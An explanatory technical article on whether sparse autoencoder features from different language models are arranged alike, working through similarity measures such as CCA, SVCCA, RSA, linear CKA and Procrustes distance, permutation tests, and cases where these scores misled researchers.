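# Comparing the feature spaces of sparse autoencoders across language models

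## Features, sparse autoencoders and the question of shared feature spaces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as flattery.

SAEs trained on different language models rarely learn the same set of features. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of SAEs trained on one model from different random starting weights. Researchers have therefore asked the looser question of whether the features in one SAE relate to one another in the same way as the features in another, even where no single feature has an exact match. If they do, some of what people learn by interpreting one model should carry over to others. One difficulty is that papers use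 "feature space" for several different objects.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector x and adds the result to x, so that x becomes x + f(x). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of transformers around this running vector, called the residual stream. Its values at a given token and layer are called activations, and most of the SAEs that researchers have compared take these activations as input.

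Comparing two models number by number does not work. Suppose someone multiplies a model's vectors by an invertible matrix and builds the inverse into the weights that read them. The outputs stay exactly the same while every coordinate changes, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out for word embeddings. Coordinate 17 of one model therefore has no particular tie to coordinate 17 of another. (In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame a detail of Adam, the standard training algorithm.)

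Neurons look like better candidates. They sit in the MLP blocks inside the layers, and each applies a nonlinear function to its own scalar input, which distinguishes it from an arbitrary direction. A neuron also has a simple effect on the residual stream, which Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* as its activation times one fixed vector. However, many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to say what would count as the counterpart of such a neuron in another model.

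The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that compressed five inputs into two dimensions and then recovered them. When all the inputs were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. They began to store more than two when each input was rarely active.

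A small example shows why it matters that concepts are rarely active. Five directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active with strength 1, its own direction gives a reading of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 and the two directions on the far side give −0.81. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the far readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading beforehand removes the neighbours' readings too, but also lowers the active concept's reading to 0.69. This works as long as only one concept is active at a time. With three or four active at once, the stray readings add up, and the network can no longer distinguish them from the readings of active concepts.

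Researchers now dispute how much of this goes on in large models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, could briefly describe most neurons of a Qwen model, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.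 In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The case for interpreting neurons directly is much stronger now than when SAEs came into use. But even if each neuron responded to a single concept, comparing two models would still require matching their neurons, because a neuron's index does not identify its counterpart in another model.

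### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Shu and colleagues set out the basic design, which has an encoder and a decoder. Call the activation vector z and its length d. The encoder multiplies z by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies the ReLU:

h = ReLU(zE + b)

The result h is the sparse code. It has m entries, one for each feature, and m, the dictionary size, is normally much larger than d. The SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small research model, that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* have 32,768 features for a residual stream of 512 dimensions, or 64 features per dimension. The decoder then turns the code back into an activation:

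ẑ = hD + c

Here c is another bias, and D is a matrix with m rows of length d. Each row is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. (Some papers write the matrices the other way round, so that decoder vectors appear as columns.) Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

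loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The squared distance between the activation and its copy is the reconstruction loss. The rest is a penalty on activity, which pushes most entries of h to zero. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss, so a large α gives a code with fewer active features and a less accurate copy. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty; its encoder keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero.

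Take an SAE with four features on a three-dimensional activation, with both biases at zero and these decoder vectors:

- feature 1: (1, 0, 0)
- feature 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- feature 3: (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- feature 4: (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder measures how far the activation points along each decoder vector. For z = (2, 0.5, 1), the four readings are 2, 1.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which gives h = (2, 1.1, 0, 0). The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 1.1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get (2, 0.66, 0.88). This is close to z, with a reconstruction loss of 0.04. The reconstruction is missing −0.2 times feature 3, because the ReLU removed that reading, and no other weights on features 1 and 2 would bring it closer to z. With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.031 and the total loss is 0.071.

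The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with sparse activations. It has no term for whether a feature matches a concept the model uses or a feature in another SAE, and quite different dictionaries can reach a similar loss.

### Three things called a feature space

The most direct meaning of "feature space" is the decoder matrix D, which has one row per feature and one column per coordinate of the model. People compare the geometry of its rows, such as which decoder vectors lie close together and which point in opposite directions. Rotating the whole space preserves these distances and angles, so they can be compared between models even though the coordinates cannot. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so before any comparison, researchers must match the rows of one matrix to the rows of the other.

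SAEs can also be compared through their activation tables. An activation table records the value of every feature at every token of a text, with one row per token and one column per feature. It does not contain the model's own coordinates, so tables from models of different sizes can be compared, provided that both models split the text into the same tokens. Two features that fire on the same tokens have correlated columns, though their neighboring decoder vectors may be quite different.

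One can also consider the span of a chosen set of decoder vectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. Any 512 vectors in general position span a 512-dimensional space, so a dictionary of 32,768 vectors will almost certainly span all of it, as would 32,768 random vectors. Comparing spans is therefore informative for small sets, such as the features that respond to the names of months, but not for two complete dictionaries on one model.

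Two SAEs can share no decoder vectors and still span the same space, as an example in two dimensions shows. SAE A has the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The closest vectors between the two SAEs are 37 degrees apart, but both pairs span the whole plane. Both SAEs can reconstruct the activation (1, 2) exactly, A with the code (1, 2) and B with the code (2.2, 0.4). Their decoders also match up to a rotation, since each consists of two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

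If we replace B with SAE C, whose vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the span is still the plane, but the geometry changes because C's two vectors are only 16 degrees apart. Comparing spans would therefore make A and C look identical, even though comparing angles would show that they differ.

Two SAEs can share a span and a geometry and still differ in which activations within that span they can express. Features can only be added, not subtracted, so A reaches one quarter of the plane and B reaches a different quarter. A reproduces the activation (1, 0) exactly. For the same input, B, with the same kind of encoder as before, produces (0.36, 0.48), which is off by 0.8.

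### Why the spaces might match

In research on reverse-engineering neural networks, universality is the idea that different models arrive at the same internal parts. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a weak version. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits (features together with the weights that connect them) arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim only that there are common principles, which each model implements with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

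Chughtai and colleagues tested the distinction between weak and strong universality on a task where they could work out the right answer. They trained small networks to compose the elements of a group. For example, given two ways of reordering five objects, the network had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as one followed by the other. Such operations can be written as matrices in a few basic ways, called the irreducible representations of the group. Every network they examined, across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each, turned its inputs into matrices from these representations, multiplied them and read off the answer. But the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. In 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, two representations came up most often and one never did. The team took this as good evidence for weak universality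 and against strong universality.

In these networks, different irreducible representations occupy perpendicular subspaces. If two networks learned non-overlapping sets of representations, they would follow the same algorithm but have no direction in common. Weak universality therefore does not guarantee that two feature spaces look alike. The networks do share the set of representations available to them. Chughtai and colleagues, who did not test language models, suggest that real tasks may also have such a set, a "periodic table" of universal features.

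Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a bolder claim. They propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. They expect scale to drive this for several reasons: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world in which images and texts are both one-to-one records of the same discrete events. There, certain networks that learn which observations occur close together end up with vectors whose inner products equal, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the events:

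log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a and b occur together and how often they would do so by chance. One-to-one records leave these probabilities unchanged, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on text learn the same inner products.

Such a table determines a set of vectors only up to rotation. If one model's activations were exactly a rotated copy of another's, rotating the weights of any SAE for the first would produce an equally good SAE for the second, with the same codes and the same loss. Full convergence would therefore mean that matching dictionaries exist, but two separate training runs might still not find them.

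The measured convergence is far from complete. Huh and colleagues compared models by listing each item's nearest neighbours in both and taking the share that the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other, and better language models shared more with vision models. But the score between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, though this is well above chance when the lists are short and the collection is large. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

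Later work casts doubt on the trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only under this nearest-neighbour score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this challenge to mean that part of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

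All this evidence concerns how models arrange inputs, not SAE features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the further assumption needed to extend it to SAE features, which is that the shared reality behind the data must itself be sparse, with only a few of its variables active at a time. If that is right, SAEs on different models all have the same variables to recover.

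An older motive comes from AI alignment research. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary. For example, a gear's rotation angle summarizes a vast number of atoms. If so, a wide variety of minds and machines should learn roughly the same summaries, and these should be the concepts people already use. Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim and said the tools to test it were still missing.

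SAEs offered one tool for comparing features across models. Many features in one model have no exact counterpart in another, which contradicts the strong form of universality. Lan and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, analogous feature universality, which holds that features differ between models but are arranged similarly, up to transformations such as rotation.

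## How the similarity measures work and what each one ignores

To test their claim, Lan and colleagues borrowed measures that earlier researchers used to compare how two networks, or a brain and a network, respond to the same stimuli. These measures take two matrices, X and Y, with the same number of rows n. Each row of X must describe the same item as the corresponding row of Y. The columns need not correspond, and their number can differ, so X could have 512 columns and Y 768.

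### What a row stands for

In the older literature, each row of an activation matrix corresponds to one input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) defines X as the activations of one set of neurons on n examples, and Y as the activations of another set on the same n examples. The rows are already paired because the experimenter fed both networks the same images or sentences. The score measures how similarly the two networks arrange those inputs.

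Lan and colleagues use decoder vectors as the rows instead. Each row of X is the decoder vector of a feature in one SAE, and the same row of Y is the decoder vector of the matched feature in the other. The comparison now measures whether the two dictionaries arrange their features alike, and neither matrix contains any inputs.

The features of two SAEs have no built-in pairing, so Lan and colleagues run the same text through both models and match each feature in one SAE to the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. A low score can therefore come from a real difference in geometry or from bad pairs. Some features have no counterpart in the other SAE, but a rule that pairs every feature will match them anyway. For this reason, Lan and colleagues score only a subset of the features, and their result applies only to that subset.

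The change also affects how much each concept counts. A concept that appears in half of the inputs affects half of the rows in a matrix of inputs, but each feature has only one row in a matrix of decoder vectors, no matter how often it fires.

### Which differences should count

Two matrices are almost never identical, so a similarity measure has to ignore some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes first deciding which transformations leave a representation equivalent for the purpose at hand, then picking a measure whose score those transformations do not change. Three kinds of transformation matter most here.

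- A rotation replaces X by XR, where R preserves all distances and angles between rows. In this literature, rotations include reflections.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number.
- An invertible linear map replaces X by XM, where M is any matrix that another matrix can undo. It can stretch one direction, squash another and change the angles between rows.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should change when a network's activations are transformed by an invertible linear map. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted it to stay the same, since the next layer of the network can undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that these maps affect training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar high-variance directions. A score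 that ignores invertible linear maps ignores how much variance each direction has, so it discards this similarity.

An invertible linear map can change the angles between decoder vectors, and therefore how much features in superposition interfere with each other. A similarity measure that is invariant to such maps cannot detect these changes.

One small example separates the measures. Let A and B be these matrices, where B is A with its first column stretched by 3:

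| Row | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Most of the measures require centred columns, meaning that each column has an average of zero. Both matrices already meet this condition.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on columns. A column is a list of n numbers, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space, and Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the subspace that its columns span. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

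ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

Canonical correlation analysis then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same matrix. The process stops when the smaller matrix runs out of columns. The correlations of these pairs, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are the canonical correlations. They lie between 0 and 1, and the usual score is their mean.

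Canonical correlations can be computed directly, without searching for the most correlated directions. Let P be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X, and let Q be a matrix that does the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of PᵀQ, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions.

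The columns of A are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and those of B are (3, −3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Dividing each column by its length removes the stretch and gives the same two vectors for both matrices. PᵀQ is then the identity matrix, both singular values are 1, and the CCA score is 1. This score means that any weighted sum of A's columns can also be written as a weighted sum of B's. Any other invertible linear map would also leave the score at 1, since it mixes the columns without changing their span.

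This tolerance is a problem when the matrices have many columns. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this invariance gives the same value for all matrices whose columns span the whole n-dimensional space. Two sets of 2,000 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions would match perfectly under CCA, so the method needs many more rows than columns.

### SVCCA and projection weighting

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same say in the mean as the largest one. Raghu and colleagues therefore discard the small directions first. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), begins with the singular value decomposition of each centred matrix:

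X = USVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in order of importance, and the squares of the numbers on the diagonal of S are proportional to the variance along each. SVCCA keeps just enough directions to account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%. It does the same for Y, runs CCA on what remains and averages the correlations:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

Here k is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. An experiment by Raghu and colleagues supports the idea that few directions matter. They restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to the top 25 directions SVCCA found, and the classifier was nearly as accurate as with the full layer.

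In the example, A has half of its variance in each column, while B has 90% in the first and 10% in the second. A 99% cut keeps all of these directions, so SVCCA is 1, like CCA. But if we stretch A's first column by 10, that column holds 99.01% of the variance and the cut removes the second. If we stretch the second column by 10 instead, the cut removes the first. SVCCA between these two new matrices is 0 because the remaining columns are uncorrelated, while CCA is still 1. Rotation and uniform scaling never change SVCCA. Other invertible linear maps leave it unchanged only if the cut keeps the same directions.

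Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the hard cut with weights. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer in mid-training and the finished layer kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took the corresponding directions to be noise, which drags a plain mean down. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), each correlation counts according to how much of the original matrix its direction accounts for:

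αᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + …

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The xⱼ are the columns of X, and hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of these columns that CCA finds, scaled to length 1. Every correlation between A and B is 1, so PWCCA is 1 whatever the weights.

A third matrix, C, shows how the weights affect the score. Its rows are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The first column of C is proportional to the first column of B, and its second column is uncorrelated with both columns of B. The canonical correlations between B and C are therefore 1 and 0, with an unweighted mean of 0.5. The weights computed from B are 4.24 for the shared direction and 1.41 for the other, which gives a PWCCA of 0.75. The weights computed from C are 1.41 and 2, which gives a PWCCA of 0.41. So a PWCCA score is hard to interpret unless its author states which matrix the weights came from.

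PWCCA also depends on the choice of axes, because its formula sums absolute values column by column. Rotating the matrix that supplies the weights can change the score, which is a problem when two models share no axes. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence, and that the result equals the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains.

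### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced the same lack of matching columns in neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which point in a brain scan. Their solution, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every two rows within each matrix, then compares the two tables of distances. The rows and columns of both tables stand for the same stimuli, so the tables are directly comparable even though the original measurements are not. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, describes such a table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises.

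RSA is a family of measures. The user chooses an inner function, which gives the distance between two rows, and an outer function, which compares the two tables. With Euclidean distance inside and Spearman's rank correlation outside, the calculation for A and B has six distances to compare:

| Pair of rows | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
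| 3 and 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1.41 | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.5 |

Equal distances share the average of the ranks they occupy. Subtracting the mean rank, which is 3.5 in both matrices, leaves +2, +2 and four values of −1 in A, and +2.5, −2.5 and four zeros in B. Multiplying the two values for each pair of rows and adding the products gives 5 − 5 + 0 = 0, so the rank correlation is 0. Rows 1 and 2 are far apart in both matrices, which contributes the +5. Rows 3 and 4 are tied for farthest apart in A but are the closest pair in B, which contributes the −5.

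That zero exaggerates the difference. For any stretch factor between 1 and 1.73, RSA in this example is 0.98. Above 1.73, the distance between rows 3 and 4 falls below the four mixed distances, and the score jumps to 0. With hundreds of rows, such jumps largely average out. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks, gives 0.32 for A and B.

The inner function matters even more. Kriegeskorte and colleagues commonly use 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two rows. With only two columns, this distance can only be 0 or 2. It is the same in A and B for every pair of rows, so RSA is 1. Correlation distance also depends on the axes, because it subtracts the average of each row's entries. Rotating A by 90 degrees changes the correlation distance between rows 1 and 3 from 2 to 0, although the shape stays the same. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance.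 Lan and colleagues name both Pearson correlation and Euclidean distance for the inner step of their SAE comparison, but of the two, only Euclidean distance would give the rotation-invariant score they want.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, also compares tables of pairs. In the linear version, each entry is the inner product of two rows after centring, so the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one reads each as a single long list of numbers:

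CKA = (sum of all KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √[(sum of all Kᵢⱼ²) × (sum of all Lᵢⱼ²)]

One can get the same number from the columns, which is usually quicker. Writing ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For A and B, the matrices AᵀB, AᵀA and BᵀB are all diagonal, with entries (6, 2), (2, 2) and (18, 2). The numerator of CKA is 6² + 2² = 40. The denominator is √(2² + 2²) × √(18² + 2²) = √8 × √328 ≈ 51.2, so CKA is about 0.78.

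Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA as a version of CCA that weights each match between a direction in X and a direction in Y by the variance along both. In the example, the stretched column contributes 2 × 18 = 36 to the numerator and the other column contributes 2 × 2 = 4. A high CKA therefore means that the high-variance directions agree, while low-variance directions hardly affect it. Rotation and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged, but a general invertible linear map can change it.

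CKA scores are easy to misread. Half of A's variance lies along its first column, so however far we stretch that column, CKA between A and the stretched version never falls below 0.71. A score of 0.78 in this example is therefore closer to the lowest score that stretching can produce than to 1, the score for a perfect match.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the matching layer 99.3% of the time, and the plain mean of the canonical correlations (the CCA mean) 1.4%. Linear CKA did not keep this advantage on transformers trained to translate, where it identified 74% to 96% of the layers and the CCA mean 85% to 95%, depending on where in the layer the team took the activations.

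### Procrustes distance and principal angles

Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the idea of "the same up to rotation" literally. It turns one matrix as close to the other as possible and measures what is left:

distance = minimum over rotations R of ‖XR − Y‖

The square of the minimum distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. For A and B this is 4 + 20 − 2 × (6 + 2) = 8, so the distance is 2.83. No rotation reduces this distance, and all of it comes from rows 1 and 2, each of which moved by 2.

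Procrustes distance is 0 for a perfect match. Unlike the other scores, it changes under uniform scaling, so A and 2A have a distance of 2 even though they have the same shape. Researchers who want to ignore size first divide each matrix by its norm, which reduces the distance between A and B to 0.46. Klabunde and colleagues note that Procrustes distance is a true metric. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, then X cannot be far from Z, which CCA and CKA scores do not guarantee.

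Principal angles measure how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. For example, two planes in three dimensions that share a line and are tilted 30 degrees apart around it have principal angles of 0 and 30 degrees. If the columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span one subspace, and the columns of Q are the same for the other, the singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles.

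This is the same calculation as in CCA, where the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of two centred matrices. SAE researchers can also apply it to the span of a set of decoder vectors. The rows then no longer need to correspond, because any other features with the same span give the same angles, but the columns must, because both subspaces have to lie in one space. The angles therefore make sense for two SAEs on one model, but for two different models researchers must first fit a map between the models' activations.

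Random subspaces also overlap. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional residual stream would therefore score about 0.20.

The table lists which changes to one of the two matrices leave each measure unchanged.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | A against B |
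|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut | 1 |
| PWCCA | not in the matrix that supplies the weights | yes | not in the matrix that supplies the weights | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| RSA, correlation distance and Spearman | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.78 |
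| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | 2.83 |
| Principal angles between row spans | only if both matrices turn together | yes | no | 0° and 0° |

### The permutation test

Unrelated matrices do not generally score 0 on these measures. Their chance score depends on the measure and on the numbers of rows and columns, so researchers estimate it for each comparison. They keep X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y many times, and recompute the score after each shuffle. These scores form a null distribution, which they compare with the real score. Shuffling preserves the geometry of Y, including its distances and variances, and destroys only the correspondence between the rows of Y and those of X.

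*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the formula for the p-value after K shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.001. The usual threshold is 0.05, which Lan and colleagues also use. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same threshold with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

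The rows of B have only 24 possible orders, so we can check them all. In 8 of them, including the real one, the two long rows of B are paired with either rows 1 and 2 of A or rows 3 and 4, and CKA is 0.78. In the other 16, CKA is 0.39. The average is 0.52, and the exact p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. CCA is 1 in the same 8 orders and 0.5 in the rest, so its p-value is also 0.33 despite its perfect score, and four rows are too few to show that the pairing matters.

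With many rows, by contrast, even tiny scores become statistically significant. Debiased CKA is a corrected version of CKA whose average over random pairings is exactly zero. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a 2026 paper, gives its average squared value over random pairings of m rows as 2/(m(m − 3)). For 1,000 rows, this makes the typical chance score about 0.0014. A debiased CKA of 0.01 would be seven times as large and would pass any ordinary significance test, yet two matrices with that score have almost nothing in common. A small p-value is evidence that the pairing carries some information, but it doesn't measure how similar the matrices are.

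RSA also needs the shuffle because the distances it compares are not independent. A table for 100 rows contains 4,950 distances, and each row takes part in 99 of them. The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, so it would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a neuroscience paper on sighted and blind people, gives this dependence as a reason for shuffling the labels in its analysis.

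*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also proposes a score for the amount of similarity above chance. Let τ be the value that only 5% of the null distribution exceeds. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. If researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, the test must repeat that search for each shuffle. Each shuffle applies to every layer of one model, and the best score from that shuffle goes into the null distribution. Otherwise deeper models look more similar simply because they have more pairs of layers.

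According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, this repair also has a weakness. The threshold for a maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not have the highest real score. Suppose two small models have a chance score of 0.1 at every layer pair and a best real score of 0.4. Two large models have a best real score of 0.5 at a pair where the chance score is also 0.1, but their chance score reaches 0.45 at another pair. Calibration gives about 0.33 for the small models and 0.09 for the large ones, which reverses their order. Debiased CKA avoids this because its chance score is zero at every layer pair.

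When the rows are features, what a test shows also depends on which rows are shuffled. Lan and colleagues run two tests on groups of features, such as those for emotions. One shuffles the pairing within the group, and the other tests whether the group scores higher than randomly chosen sets of features of the same size. Neither test establishes that each feature is paired with its exact counterpart. A pairing could match month features with month features and colour features with colour features, but in the wrong order within each group. Nearly every shuffle of all the rows would break up these groups, so the pairing could easily reach a p-value of 0.001. To test whether January is paired with January, one would have to shuffle the months only among themselves.

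## Cases in which representational similarity scores misled

Most documented failures of these measures come from comparisons of network activations, because researchers used the measures for that purpose for years before Lan and colleagues applied them to decoder vectors. The causes are mathematical, so the same failures can occur with any pair of matrices.

### CCA with too few rows

Early work with SVCCA suggested that networks trained from different seeds had little in common in their middle layers. The 2019 layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, which linear CKA passed and the CCA mean failed, pointed to the measure instead. On the image networks, the rest of the CCA family did badly too:

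| Measure | Correct layer identified |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Most CCA-based measures did about as well as that, and changing the SVCCA cut-off did not help. The plain CCA mean did much worse than guessing, so something must have biased it towards the wrong layers.

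The likely cause is the ratio of columns to rows. After centring, n − 1 independent columns span the whole space available to a matrix with n rows, so CCA gives a perfect score whatever the other matrix contains.

The score climbs well before that point. For two unrelated matrices, the squared canonical correlations average about p/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows and p is the number of columns in the wider matrix. With 512 columns, that is 0.05 for 10,000 rows, 0.51 for 1,000 rows and 1 for 513 rows. When rows are few, a wide layer therefore gets a high score against almost any layer, including those at the wrong depth. The SVCCA cut reduces the number of columns, but it only helps much when a few directions hold nearly all the variance.

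The CCA mean did well in the transformer version of the test, where Kornblith and colleagues had 75,804 tokens as rows, far more than the number of columns. PWCCA identified 87% to 96% of the layers. This fits the explanation, although the architecture had changed too.

Anyone who uses CCA or SVCCA should report the score that unrelated matrices of the same shape would get. With 512-dimensional decoder vectors, 100 feature pairs are far too few for plain CCA.

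### The same bias in CKA

Linear CKA does not saturate as abruptly, but it also rises when rows are scarce. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. An approximation they cite for the expected score can be written as

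chance CKA ≈ √[ p/(p + n + 1) × q/(q + n + 1) ]

where n is the number of rows and p and q are the numbers of columns. For their reference matrix, this gives 0.07 against 10 columns, 0.50 against 1,024 and 0.71 against 250,000. If both matrices had 250,000 columns, it would be 0.996. None of these matrices has anything to do with any other.

The inflated CKA scores come from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. Each diagonal entry is a row's inner product with itself, so it is positive. In a space with many dimensions, random rows are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. Both tables are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA, which measures their overlap, is high however the rows are paired.

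Neuroscientists are in this situation, since brain scans have many measurements per image and few images. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people who had looked at the same pictures. They used fMRI, which measures blood flow, and MEG, which measures magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose steadily through the layers of both classifiers, but it rose in the same way after the team shuffled the brain data, so the rise alone was not evidence about vision. The unshuffled data scored slightly higher than the shuffled data for fMRI and no higher for MEG.

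Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had added in an updated version of their paper, removes the diagonals' contribution and adjusts the centring to match. It gave a score of zero for random data, shuffled data and MEG, and a small positive score for fMRI. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had already used an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero, to compute CKA in small batches when the activations did not fit in memory. Still, Murphy and colleagues note that papers kept using the biased version.

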